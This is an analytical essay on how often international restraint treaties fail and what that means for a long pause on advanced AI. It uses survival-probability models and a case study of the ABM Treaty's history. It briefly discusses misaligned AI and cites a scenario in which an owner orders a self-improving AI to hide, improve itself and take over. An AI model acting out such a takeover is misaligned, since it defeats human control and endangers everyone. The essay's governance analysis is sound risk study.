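# Failure rates of international restraint regimes and the durability of AI governance

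## What a restraint regime is and why its failure rate matters

A restraint regime is a treaty, pledge or shared practice by which states or companies forgo something they could do. Governments have set up such regimes for nuclear weapons, missile defences, biological weapons and chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and researchers have lately proposed them for artificial intelligence. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, points out that several nuclear arms control treaties have collapsed in recent years, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has endured. A regime for AI might have to last for decades, so it matters how often such regimes break down.

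### The argument from accumulating risk

The worry about duration starts from an argument about AI itself:

1. Many actors will become able to build dangerous AI.
2. They will stay able to build it for many years.
3. Each of those years carries some chance that one of them does build it.
4. A chance that returns every year adds up, so the event becomes close to certain unless something ends the chance.

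"Dangerous" here mostly means misaligned AI, a system that pursues aims its developers did not intend and would not accept. The extreme case is a misaligned superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in a 2022 list of reasons to expect failure, published on the institute's website, that two years after the leading actor gains the capability to destroy the world, five others will have it. He didn't derive those figures, but the mechanism is familiar, since chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. If the leader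 stopped, a developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years at that pace, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a real pause, though AI systems that do research themselves could speed up progress. The gap near the top is already small. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses a figure of about seven months for the American lead over China.

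An optimist can more plausibly dispute how long the danger will last. BlueDot Impact's *Global vulnerability*, a synthesis of earlier writing on AI governance, describes a window that opens when some organisation knows how to build powerful AI and may close soon after some organisation knows how to build it safely. If safety comes within months, the yearly chances have no time to add up. BlueDot Impact expects a substantial delay, partly because safety researchers may need the risky systems as tools and test beds. The argument therefore requires alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) to come late, but not to be extraordinarily hard.

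Even a complete solution to alignment might not end the period of risk. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a scenario in which every AI system does what its owner wants, and more and more systems can improve themselves. Eventually an owner tells one to hide, improve itself and take over.

In an earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy a system that might turn on them. Each deployment may add only a little to the risk, and the deployer gets the profit or power while everyone shares the danger. As more actors gain the capability, their caution varies more widely, and some will be overconfident or willing to take more risk. Carlsmith writes that small risks can accumulate over time and across many actors.

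He also gives reasons for doubt. Drug companies compete fiercely without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because regulation and liability have raised minimum standards. The safety of different AI systems may also be correlated. If the common training methods turn out to produce safe systems, a hundred developers pose little more danger than one. This second doubt weakens the word "certain" in the conclusion. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that advanced AI is safe by default cannot put the chance of catastrophe above 70 per cent, however many years they count. The argument supports near-certainty only if the yearly chance of catastrophe is real and persists.

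Yearly risks add up over time, as homeowners find when they buy flood insurance. *Flood Maps*, a page from the US emergency agency FEMA, classes a place as high-risk if it has at least a 1 per cent chance of flooding in any year. Over a 30-year mortgage, that means at least a one-in-four chance of a flood, because even at 1 per cent a year the chance of staying dry is 0.99 to the power of 30, or about 74 per cent. Over 300 years, it falls to about 5 per cent. For AI, the corresponding yearly risk is the catastrophe hazard, which is the chance of an AI catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. Cumulative hazard is the sum of these yearly hazards, and the larger it is, the smaller the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

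Humanity has a good chance of surviving indefinitely if the risk of extinction shrinks fast enough. *What is existential security?* quotes an example from the philosopher Toby Ord in which the risk is 1 per cent this century and falls by a tenth in every century after that. Humanity then has a better than 90 per cent chance of never going extinct, because the risks from all those centuries sum to only 10 per cent. Long-term survival therefore requires something that ends the yearly risk or keeps reducing it, and the obvious candidate is an agreement not to build the technology that causes it.

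### Governments can agree to stop, and agreements can fail

For years many people in AI safety treated this reply as naive. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* argued that they were dismissing a large range of options without much thought. There are now detailed proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times that many. Coalition authorities would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better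 algorithms.

The plan is deliberately broad. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next actor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

All four of the plan's lead authors work at MIRI, and their agreement attempts something close to an exception Yudkowsky made in his list. The list treats joint restraint by the powerful as something that "just delays this time limit", except for a complete halt to progress in both hardware and software across the whole Earth. Yudkowsky now argues for a ban. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a ban is realistic if leaders come to understand the danger, and that it must have real monitoring and strict enforcement.

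*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* reports a calculation in which a perceived chance of catastrophe of around 10 per cent could be enough to keep two rivals in such a deal, even if they could otherwise gain by breaking it. It assumes that each rival values winning the AI race about one and a half times as highly as the existing balance of power, and that whoever defects first has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning. A rough check supports the 10 per cent figure. If staying in the deal is worth 1 and defeat is worth 0, defecting is worth at most 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125. A 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe as bad as defeat cuts that to about 1.01, so a government that considers catastrophe even slightly worse than defeat will prefer to stay.

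Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion with different numbers. In his example, a country faces a 50 per cent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Each side then does best to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.

Both calculations depend on what governments believe. If they perceived the risk as 1 per cent instead of 10, defection in the first example would be worth 1.11 and the incentive to stay would disappear. An election or a promising safety result can change these beliefs, so an agreement that is stable now may not be stable in ten years. Carlsmith names a change of political leadership as one reason a member might pull out.

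Governments can agree to restraint, but their agreements can also fail. Scher and colleagues expect that their halt might have to last for decades. Yet they acknowledge, in a footnote to the full version of their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that treaties of unlimited duration sometimes end when parties withdraw in a way that makes them ineffective. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of maintaining restraint for at least a few years, perhaps a fair bit longer, but sees serious and possibly fatal obstacles to a pause of decades. The regime therefore has its own yearly chance of failing. Once it fails, the catastrophe hazard returns, perhaps higher than before, because the technology may have become cheaper in the meantime. Whether the regime ends the danger or postpones it depends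 on how its chance of failure compares with the chance of catastrophe over time.

### Failure rates, verification and breakout

The failure rate of a regime is the chance that a working regime will stop restraining in a given year. Its survival probability is the chance that it is still working after a given number of years. As with the flood figures, a regime with a constant failure rate of 1 per cent a year has a survival probability of about 74 per cent after thirty years, while at 5 per cent a year it is about 21 per cent. For a halt that has to last decades, the difference between those two rates matters more than anything else, and nobody can tell from a treaty's text which rate applies.

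A treaty's chance of failure can change over time, whereas the chance of a "100-year flood" is 1 per cent every year, even straight after one, as USGS's *Where can I find flood maps?* explains. A treaty may become less likely to fail as governments build inspectorates and get used to complying, or more likely to fail as the forbidden technology gets easier to make. A single yearly rate for a treaty is therefore an average over good and bad years.

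Members try to keep the failure rate down through verification, meaning inspection, monitoring or data exchange by which parties check each other's compliance. For AI, Scher and colleagues would combine chip inspections with supply-chain tracking, records of power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. The main aim is to detect a breakout, in which a party rushes, openly or secretly, to acquire the capability that the regime forbids. Verification can lengthen the response window, the time the other parties have to act between detecting a breakout and its success, but it cannot stop a breakout by itself. Data centres are easier to monitor because they are large and draw a lot of power. Algorithmic research doesn't need such visible facilities, and Carlsmith counts the difficulty of restricting it among his biggest uncertainties about international restraint.

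### Formal survival and effective restraint

A treaty can be "still working" in two senses. Formal survival means that the treaty remains in force in law, whether or not its members obey it. Effective restraint means that the forbidden activity does not take place, whatever the treaty's legal status. A member can secretly run a forbidden programme for years while a treaty remains in force, and states can refrain from an activity for decades although the treaty against it never took effect. Erosion lies between full restraint and none, and is the loss of a regime's restraining force before its legal end or without one.

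Even a country's legal status under a treaty can be unclear. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as legitimate.

Only effective restraint matters for the AI argument, because a misaligned system does the same harm whether or not a treaty forbade it. People are tempted to count legal endings instead because these are much easier to find and date. Such a count misses violations that nobody discovered and includes exits after which the departing state never did what the regime forbade.

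With both standards in view, a regime can fail in five ways.

- A party withdraws lawfully. Many treaties have a withdrawal clause, an article that lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a period of notice. Some require the party to name the extraordinary events that drove it out. Omitting the clause does not quite lock the door. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, still allows an exit if all parties consent, if they meant to permit withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. It also leaves a narrow opening after a fundamental change of circumstances. For an AI agreement, Finke thinks, one likely change would be an outside state gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.
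- The parties fall out over cheating. One accuses another of a breach, the accused denies it or makes a charge of its own, and the treaty breaks down over the quarrel. Nobody has to have cheated. Verification too weak to clear an honest party will do.
- The term runs out. A treaty with a fixed end date lapses unless the parties renew it. Finke points out that AI developers who were confident of non-renewal could use the remaining time to prepare for a bigger push, so restraint may erode before the date arrives.
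- The treaty never becomes binding. Governments sign, but too few ratify, or a state whose ratification the treaty requires stays out. This is a failure in law from the start, and it can coexist with effective restraint.
- A member violates the treaty in secret. The treaty has full formal survival, the other members go on complying, and the response window does not open until somebody finds out. For a technology that could do irreversible harm on first use, this is probably the worst of the five.

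One collapse can involve several of these. For example, a secret violation comes to light, the parties argue over the evidence for years, and the accuser then leaves under the withdrawal clause. A historian who dates the failure to the formal exit will conclude that the regime lasted much longer than one who dates it to the first violation, and will estimate a lower failure rate from the same events.

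## When a regime that can fail ends a danger and when it only delays it

A restraint regime with a constant failure rate is certain to fail eventually, whatever the cause, and one with a falling rate may be too. But such a regime can still be worth having if someone finds a safe way to build the technology before it fails. The arithmetic for telling whether a regime ends a danger or only delays it is fairly simple, but for AI the inputs are guesses.

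### From a failure rate to a survival probability

Write λ(t) for the failure rate t years after a regime begins, and S(t) for its survival probability. The usual way to get from one to the other, which *Survival Analysis Revisited* (2025) uses in a study of the risk of falls, is to cut time into short intervals:

1. Divide the period from 0 to t into many intervals of length Δ.
2. A regime that is working at the start of an interval gets through it with a chance of about 1 − λΔ.
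3. To reach year t it must get through every interval, so S(t) is the product of all these chances.
4. When Δ is tiny, 1 − λΔ is almost exactly exp(−λΔ), where exp means the number e (about 2.718) raised to a power. Multiplying powers of e adds their exponents, so the product is e raised to minus the sum of all the λΔ.

As the intervals shrink, that sum becomes an integral, the area under the curve of λ:

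S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du)

The integral is the cumulative hazard. If λ is constant, it is just λ times t, which gives these survival probabilities:

| Failure rate | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% a year | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 5% a year | 61% | 8% | 0.7% |

(A yearly failure rate is slightly higher than the probability of failing within a year, but the difference is too small to matter here. A 5 per cent probability corresponds to a rate of 5.13 per cent.) Diplomats would probably consider a regime with a failure rate of 2 per cent a year sturdy, yet it has about a one-in-seven chance of lasting a century.

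A constant failure rate also means that a regime that has worked for fifty years has the same chance of lasting another ten as one that began yesterday. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that only a constant rate has this property, which is called memorylessness. The failure rate of real treaties probably does change with age, and the natural hope is that it falls.

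### A falling rate may not fall fast enough

Two hypothetical regimes both start with a failure rate, λ, of 4 per cent a year. In the first, λ = 1/(25 + t) after t years, so the rate falls to 2 per cent after 25 years and 0.8 per cent after a century. In the second, λ = 25/(25 + t)², so the rate falls to 1 per cent after 25 years and 0.16 per cent after a century.

The first regime's cumulative hazard is the natural logarithm of (25 + t)/25, which grows slowly but without limit, so its survival probability, 25/(25 + t), shrinks towards zero. The second regime's cumulative hazard is t/(25 + t), which never reaches 1, so its survival probability stays above exp(−1), or about 37 per cent.

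| Failure rate, starting at 4% | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 67% | 14% | 2% | about 0 | 0 |
| 1/(25 + t) | 71% | 33% | 20% | 2% | 0 |
| 25/(25 + t)² | 75% | 51% | 45% | 38% | 37% |

Under the first falling rate, a regime of any age has an even chance of lasting that long again plus another 25 years, so at 75 it has an even chance of reaching 175. Any observer would come to trust such a regime, but it is certain to fail eventually. Its average lifetime is infinite because a few extremely long survivals dominate the average. During the first decade, it would be very hard to tell from experience which of the two rates applied, because the chance of surviving the decade is 71 per cent under the first and 75 per cent under the second.

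A regime has a chance of never failing only if the integral of λ over all future time is finite. If the integral equals H, that chance is exp(−H). If it grows without limit, the chance is zero. Statisticians call the share of a population that never experiences an event the "cure fraction", a term that *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) uses in discussing human lifespans. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply the same condition to the survival of civilisation in *Existential Risk and Growth*, and Ord's example of a shrinking extinction risk meets it.

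Nuclear war is inevitable if its yearly chance stays above some fixed floor, however low, but not if the chance shrinks fast enough. People have overlooked this condition. In *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (1985), the cryptographer Martin Hellman compared deterrence to a game in which a player tosses a coin until it comes up heads and is then shot. He argued that changing the odds to one in six or one in six hundred only prolongs the game, and that it makes no difference if the probability varies with time. The second claim is wrong if the probability shrinks fast enough.

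The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a counterexample from Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total chance for all time is only 5 per cent. The same decline would give a regime that starts with a 4 per cent yearly failure rate about an 82 per cent chance of lasting for ever. It's a demanding assumption, though, because the yearly chance has to drop by almost nine-tenths every decade.

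The Strategist also objects to treating human choices as coin tosses, and compares them instead to loaded dice, because the outcome of one throw can change the odds on the next. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963, for example, because the Cuban missile crisis had made it so likely in 1962. A scare might likewise strengthen a restraint regime, or one member's exit might weaken it by encouraging others to leave. In that case λ depends on events, and nobody can write down a single curve for it in advance. One would have to average over many possible histories, but the finite-integral condition still applies within each of them.

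Inspections can improve every year and still fail to end a danger if technology increases it quickly enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety policy shrinks the yearly hazard in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while technology multiplies it by (1 + t) to the power k. If k is below 1, the hazard summed over all future years is finite and long-term survival is possible. If k is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, even though at k = 1 the hazard falls every year. For a treaty, k would stand for how quickly whatever it bans gets cheaper and easier to hide, and how quickly the time to respond to a breakout shrinks.

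Redundancy can make a failure rate fall very fast. *Survival Strategies* (2008) considers someone storing data on drives that each have a 50 per cent chance of lasting a year. If the owner adds an independent copy every year, the chance of losing all the copies at once halves each time, and the data have about a 29 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Several separate agreements, each strong enough to restrain AI on its own, could in principle do the same. But the calculation holds only if the copies fail independently, and a crisis between the United States and China could break every agreement between them in the same month.

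### The regime as a bridge

A regime needs to last only until people can build the technology safely. Even the strictest proposals may be meant to last only that long. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

Suppose a safe method arrives at a constant rate μ per year, and the regime fails at a constant rate λ. The chance that the method arrives around year u is μ exp(−μu) for each small unit of time, and the chance that the regime is still working then is exp(−λu). Multiplying the two and adding up over all years gives the chance that the regime lasts long enough:

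μ/(μ + λ)

With μ at 10 per cent (an average wait of ten years) and λ at 4 per cent, the chance is 71 per cent. If λ is 1 per cent, it is 91 per cent. The regime's durability matters much more when a solution is distant. With an average wait of fifty years, the same two failure rates give 33 and 67 per cent.

The failure rate in the far future hardly matters if a regime only has to last a short time, until a safe method is found. With an average wait of ten years, the regime with λ = 1/(25 + t), which is certain to fail eventually, lasts long enough about 76 per cent of the time. The other regime, which has a real chance of being permanent, lasts long enough about 80 per cent of the time. For someone who expects a safe method within a decade or two, the failure rate in the early years therefore matters much more than whether the regime could be permanent.

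The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the two rates are independent, with restraint doing nothing to slow safety research. Bostrom's argument gives reason to expect that restraint would slow it, because researchers learn faster once they have the system they are trying to make safe. Before advanced AI exists, they can study earlier systems and develop theory, but they don't know the algorithms that will eventually matter. Once they have the real system, Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then perhaps a year of fast progress, before the gains tail off. Nobody has measured these phases, which are assumptions in a model. If they are roughly right, a ban on large training runs keeps researchers in the slower phase. If the ban halved μ from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance that the regime lasts long enough would fall from 71 to 56 per cent. Restraint could also speed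 up safety research if governments moved researchers and money from building AI to making it safe.

Progress on safety can also endanger a regime. A promising but unproven safety method would give members a reason to leave, raising λ just before the wait for a proven method ended.

The formula also assumes that a safe method exists and that people will find it. Suppose μ is equally likely to be 20 per cent or zero. The average is still 10 per cent, but with λ at 4 per cent the regime lasts long enough only 42 per cent of the time. Doubt about whether alignment has a feasible solution therefore lowers the chance of success more than a fairly large drop in the treaty's durability would.

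### When a failed regime can be rebuilt

A regime can end without an immediate catastrophe, and governments may then restore restraint, perhaps because the lapse frightened them. A model of this has three states: the regime is working, the regime has lapsed, or a catastrophe has happened. Hellman, writing about nuclear war, calls the third an absorbing state, which the world can enter but not leave.

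Suppose a working regime lapses at a rate of 4 per cent a year, members rebuild it at 20 per cent a year, and the catastrophe hazard during a lapse is 5 per cent a year. Rebuilding takes five years on average if nothing else intervenes. The chance that catastrophe strikes before the regime is rebuilt is then 5/(5 + 20), or one in five, for each lapse. A century would typically bring three or four lapses, and the risk of catastrophe over that period is about 49 per cent.

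A common shortcut gives a higher figure. The regime spends about 16 of the hundred years in a lapsed state on average, and 16 years at 5 per cent is a cumulative hazard of 0.8, or a 55 per cent risk. This is too high because some centuries would contain hardly any lapsed years and others a great many, and exposure does less additional harm when it piles up in a history that is probably doomed already. (If the five-year average also counts lapses that end in catastrophe, rebuilding must be slower and the risk is about 56 per cent.)

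Changing one input at a time shows what rebuilding is worth:

| Case | Risk of catastrophe in 100 years |
|---|---|
| No regime | 99% |
| Members never rebuild after the first lapse | 94% |
| Members rebuild in five years on average | 49% |
| As above, but lapses begin at 1% a year | 17% |
| Lapses at 4%, but members rebuild in one year on average | 17% |

Getting members back into a lapsed agreement within a year would help about as much as making the agreement a quarter as likely to lapse. Treaty designers have an obvious reason to make lapses less likely, but arranging a quick return may be cheaper. It could mean keeping monitoring equipment in place, retaining staff, and maintaining a standing forum for renegotiation.

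Still, if these rates stay constant and no safe method arrives, catastrophe is certain eventually. If a safe method arrives at a rate of 10 per cent a year, whether or not the regime has lapsed, the chance that catastrophe comes first is about 5 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, it is about 24 per cent. These results are much more encouraging than those from the bridge formula alone, which counts every regime failure as a defeat.

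The model may understate the danger of a lapse. Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. If the catastrophe hazard during a lapse were 10 per cent instead of 5, each lapse would have a one-in-three chance of ending in disaster.

### The leak

So far we have assumed that a working regime removes all danger, but some would probably remain. A state could run a secret project. A small developer could stay below the legal limit on chips and make up the difference with better algorithms. People could also misuse existing AI systems, and Bostrom points out that a pause would prolong exposure to such dangers, which more advanced AI might have helped reduce. The "leak" is the catastrophe hazard that remains while the regime holds.

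Suppose the risk of catastrophe while a regime holds is half a per cent a year. Over a century, a regime that never fails would still carry a 39 per cent risk. Adding the same annual risk throughout the model with lapses raises its total from 49 to 69 per cent. An annual risk that is too high for a permanent ban can still be tolerable for a ten-year pause. If a safe method arrives at a rate of 10 per cent a year and the regime never fails, the chance that catastrophe comes first is 0.5/(10 + 0.5), or about 5 per cent.

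Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point about freezing technology in general. If technology stops at a level that carries some yearly hazard, the hazard persists and long-term survival becomes impossible. They imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The yearly danger might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the world were reset enough times, a standoff would presumably end in catastrophe. In the revised abstract of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they observe that a growing literature treats stagnation as perfectly safe, which cannot be right if any risky technology already exists.

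Their conclusion that faster technological development usually lowers long-run risk weakens the case for AI restraint much less than it may appear to. In their basic model every technology speeds up together, and they say that slowing some kinds of research while supporting others may well be better than speeding or slowing everything. A restraint regime is selective in this way, at least if it slows dangerous AI more than it slows work to make AI safe.

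Disarmament also cannot remove the danger completely. Hellman argues in *Nuclear War* that abolishing every existing nuclear weapon would leave the underlying problem, because people would still know how to build new ones and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. Knowledge of AI algorithms would similarly outlast the destruction of chips.

### Ending the danger, and what delay is worth

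Three results would count as ending the danger. Each gives humanity a chance of avoiding catastrophe that does not shrink to zero over time, though none is a guarantee.

- The regime becomes steadily more secure. Its failure rate and its leak both fall fast enough for their totals to stay finite.
- The regime goes on failing, but lapses become rarer, shorter or less dangerous so quickly that the catastrophe hazard adds up to a finite total. This also requires the leak to die away.
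- A safe method arrives before catastrophe and people adopt it widely enough to remove the original threat. A method that only careful developers use would leave the hazard in place, and so would one that made every AI obedient to an owner who might order it to seize power.

If none of these happens, the regime has only delayed the danger. At a constant failure rate of 4 per cent a year, the delay averages 25 years, which would be a large part of the remaining lives of most people alive today. But its value is limited. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, describes a simple model in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. In that model, eliminating this century's risk is worth one century, and cutting it by some fraction is worth that fraction of a century. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of work by the philosopher David Thorstad, the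 value would be overwhelming only if a fairly short period of high risk, under 50 centuries, were followed by a risk below 1 per cent a century, and each century were more valuable than the last. Thorstad finds the arguments for expecting this unconvincing.

Delay is worth more if people use it to make the eventual attempt safer. Much of the danger from superintelligence may come from building it, and postponing the attempt would not by itself reduce that danger. But if safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, ten years of delay would bring a 50 per cent risk down to about 17 per cent. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a plan along these lines by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors. Larsen wants development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year, and Kokotajlo says the extra time would let society prepare and solve more of the problems.

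How long to delay superintelligence depends on the other risks people face in the meantime. Bostrom cites a model by Binder in which the best time to build it is when the proportional gain from another year of safety work has fallen to the level of that year's background risk. Bostrom's own calculations count only the interests of people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day from disease, ageing and other causes that superintelligence might help to prevent. On that basis, the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow. If future generations count as well, much longer delays can be justified, as Bostrom argued in 2003, provided they lower the risk.

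## Lawful withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

The failure rates in these calculations have to come from history, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is a good first case because it ended in an orderly way. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and withdrew six months later, as the treaty allowed, without accusing Russia of cheating. Yet the treaty had survived a large and flagrant Soviet violation in the 1980s.

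### What the treaty banned

The ABM Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union entered into force on 3 October 1972. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars to track long-range missiles in flight and interceptor missiles to destroy them. The treaty barred both countries from using such systems to defend their whole territory. Each could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol reduced the two areas to one. Neither country could develop, test or deploy sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based ABM systems.

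Large radars take years to build, and a national missile defence cannot work without them. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, where they would be little use for guiding interceptors over the interior. Each side monitored the other with its own satellites and similar means, and a joint Standing Consultative Commission discussed doubtful cases.

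The treaty restricted missile defences partly because each new interceptor gives the other side a reason to build another warhead. Suppose a country wants 200 of its warheads to get through after it has been attacked, and each enemy interceptor stops one warhead. It would need 300 surviving warheads against 100 interceptors and 1,200 against 1,000. A country with a national defence might also feel safer striking first, since its interceptors would have to stop only the missiles that survived its attack. In the treaty's preamble, the two governments said that limits on ABM systems would help to curb the race in offensive arms. *Foundation for the Future*, a book published as talks on cutting long-range weapons neared success, argued that such cuts were possible only because the treaty limited the defences those weapons had to overcome.

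### How the withdrawal clause works

The treaty had no end date, but Article XV let either party leave:

1. The party decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests".
2. It notifies the other party and includes a statement of those events.
3. It remains bound for six months.
4. Its obligations then end, whether or not the other party agrees.

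The words "if it decides" in the article are crucial because they let each party judge for itself whether it had grounds to withdraw. The treaty defined neither "extraordinary events" nor "supreme interests", and it gave no court or commission the power to reject a party's reasons. The Standing Consultative Commission could discuss changes in the strategic situation, but it couldn't stop a party from leaving. A departing government did at least have to state its reasons, and so defend its decision in public.

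The State Department (1972) described the withdrawal clause as standard in arms control treaties since the war. It also reported that American negotiators had named one possible ground for withdrawal before signing. If the two countries failed to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years, that could jeopardise American supreme interests and justify leaving. Five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty despite having this reason to leave. At the first formal review, in the autumn of 1977, both governments concluded that the treaty was working well and needed no amendment.

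General international law offers other ways out of a treaty. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* entered into force only in 1980 and does not apply to earlier treaties, but much of it restates older custom. Its main grounds for ending a treaty or leaving one are these:

| Ground | What a state needs | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty's own terms (Article 54) | Whatever the treaty requires | Whatever the treaty requires |
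| Consent (Article 54) | The agreement of all parties | None |
| An implied right to leave a treaty with no exit clause (Article 56) | Evidence that the parties intended to allow exits, or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave | Twelve months |
| Material breach (Article 60) | Another party's violation of an essential provision | Usually three months |
| Fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62) | An unforeseen change in conditions essential to the parties' consent, which radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform | Usually three months |

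Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, if another party objects to a claim of breach or changed circumstances, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and either can start conciliation after twelve months. Article XV of the ABM Treaty involved no such delay. It was also much easier to satisfy than Article 62 of the Convention, which requires an unforeseen change that radically transforms a party's obligations. The collapse of the Soviet Union was an enormous unforeseen change, but the United States had the same obligation in 2001 as in 1972, to refrain from building a national missile defence. It would have struggled to show that the collapse had radically transformed that obligation.

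### A violation that the treaty survived

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began building an early-warning radar to cover missiles arriving from the north-east. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on the account of two Soviet arms control experts to explain why the chosen site violated the treaty. A legal site such as Norilsk had brutal weather and no infrastructure. The defence minister and the General Staff insisted on an inland site near Krasnoyarsk, which was cheaper. Officials could claim that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), the site was more than 465 miles from the nearest border, and the radar faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

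American analysts spotted the radar only after several years of construction. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reported that they did not expect it to start operating until 1987. The United States made its accusation in 1983, which left about four years to respond. Soviet officials denied the charge, but one of them, Vitaly Katayev (1986), conceded in an internal note that the radar's orientation contradicted the treaty.

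The Soviet government halted construction of the radar in October 1987. It then offered to dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, also suggested using the site for international space research. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States ruled out any new strategic arms agreement while the radar stood and said it would have to consider declaring a material breach. Such a declaration would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* explained, but it never made one.

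Mikhail Gorbachev gave way in September 1989 and promised to remove the radar without conditions. A month later Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that it had "directly and openly violated" the treaty. By the end of May 1990, the Soviet Union had started dismantling the radar, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990).

The treaty probably survived because the United States lost little by waiting. The radar was huge, slow to build and never finished, and the Soviet Union never came close to a working national missile defence. Washington could also withhold an agreement to reduce strategic weapons, which Gorbachev badly wanted. Counting every proven violation as a failure would date the end of the treaty to the early 1980s, about twenty years before it actually ended.

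### How American interests changed

The United States also put pressure on the treaty, mostly by reinterpreting it. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, traces this pressure to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in 1983. In 1985 his administration adopted a "broad" interpretation of the treaty, which allowed it to develop and test defences based on new physical principles. The Soviet Union protested, but Podvig credits the defeat of this interpretation mainly to the US Senate, which did not want presidents reinterpreting treaties without its consent.

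The next dispute was over THAAD, an American system for stopping shorter-range missiles. A Pentagon review in 1993 found that testing it would not comply with the treaty as both sides then understood it. The United States proposed to exempt any system not tested against targets faster than 5 kilometres a second. Russia also wanted to limit interceptor speed to 3 kilometres a second. After more than a year of talks without agreement, the United States declared THAAD compliant on its own authority in January 1995, and tested it that April. Two years later the countries signed protocols that permitted slower interceptors but left unresolved the hardest questions, about faster interceptors and sensors in space.

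The treaty was eroded openly, through a dispute over its meaning that satellites could not resolve as they could detect a radar in the wrong place. Russia had also weakened its position by joining the talks. Podvig notes that it could otherwise have filed a formal complaint about the THAAD test. Instead, it could only accuse the Americans of "ungentlemanly behavior".

Russia's attitude had changed as well. In 1992 President Yeltsin proposed a global missile defence that Russia and the United States would run together, and the joint statement that followed mentioned possible changes to existing treaties. According to Podvig, Russian arms manufacturers were short of state money and hoped for American contracts. That enthusiasm had faded by 1995, but Russia was still much weaker than the Soviet Union had been, and the United States had less to fear from its reaction.

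By 2001, more states were developing long-range missiles, and interceptors had improved enough for American leaders to want a limited national missile defence. Many officials in the new George W. Bush administration also doubted that formal arms control treaties did much for American security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025).

### The notice and the exit

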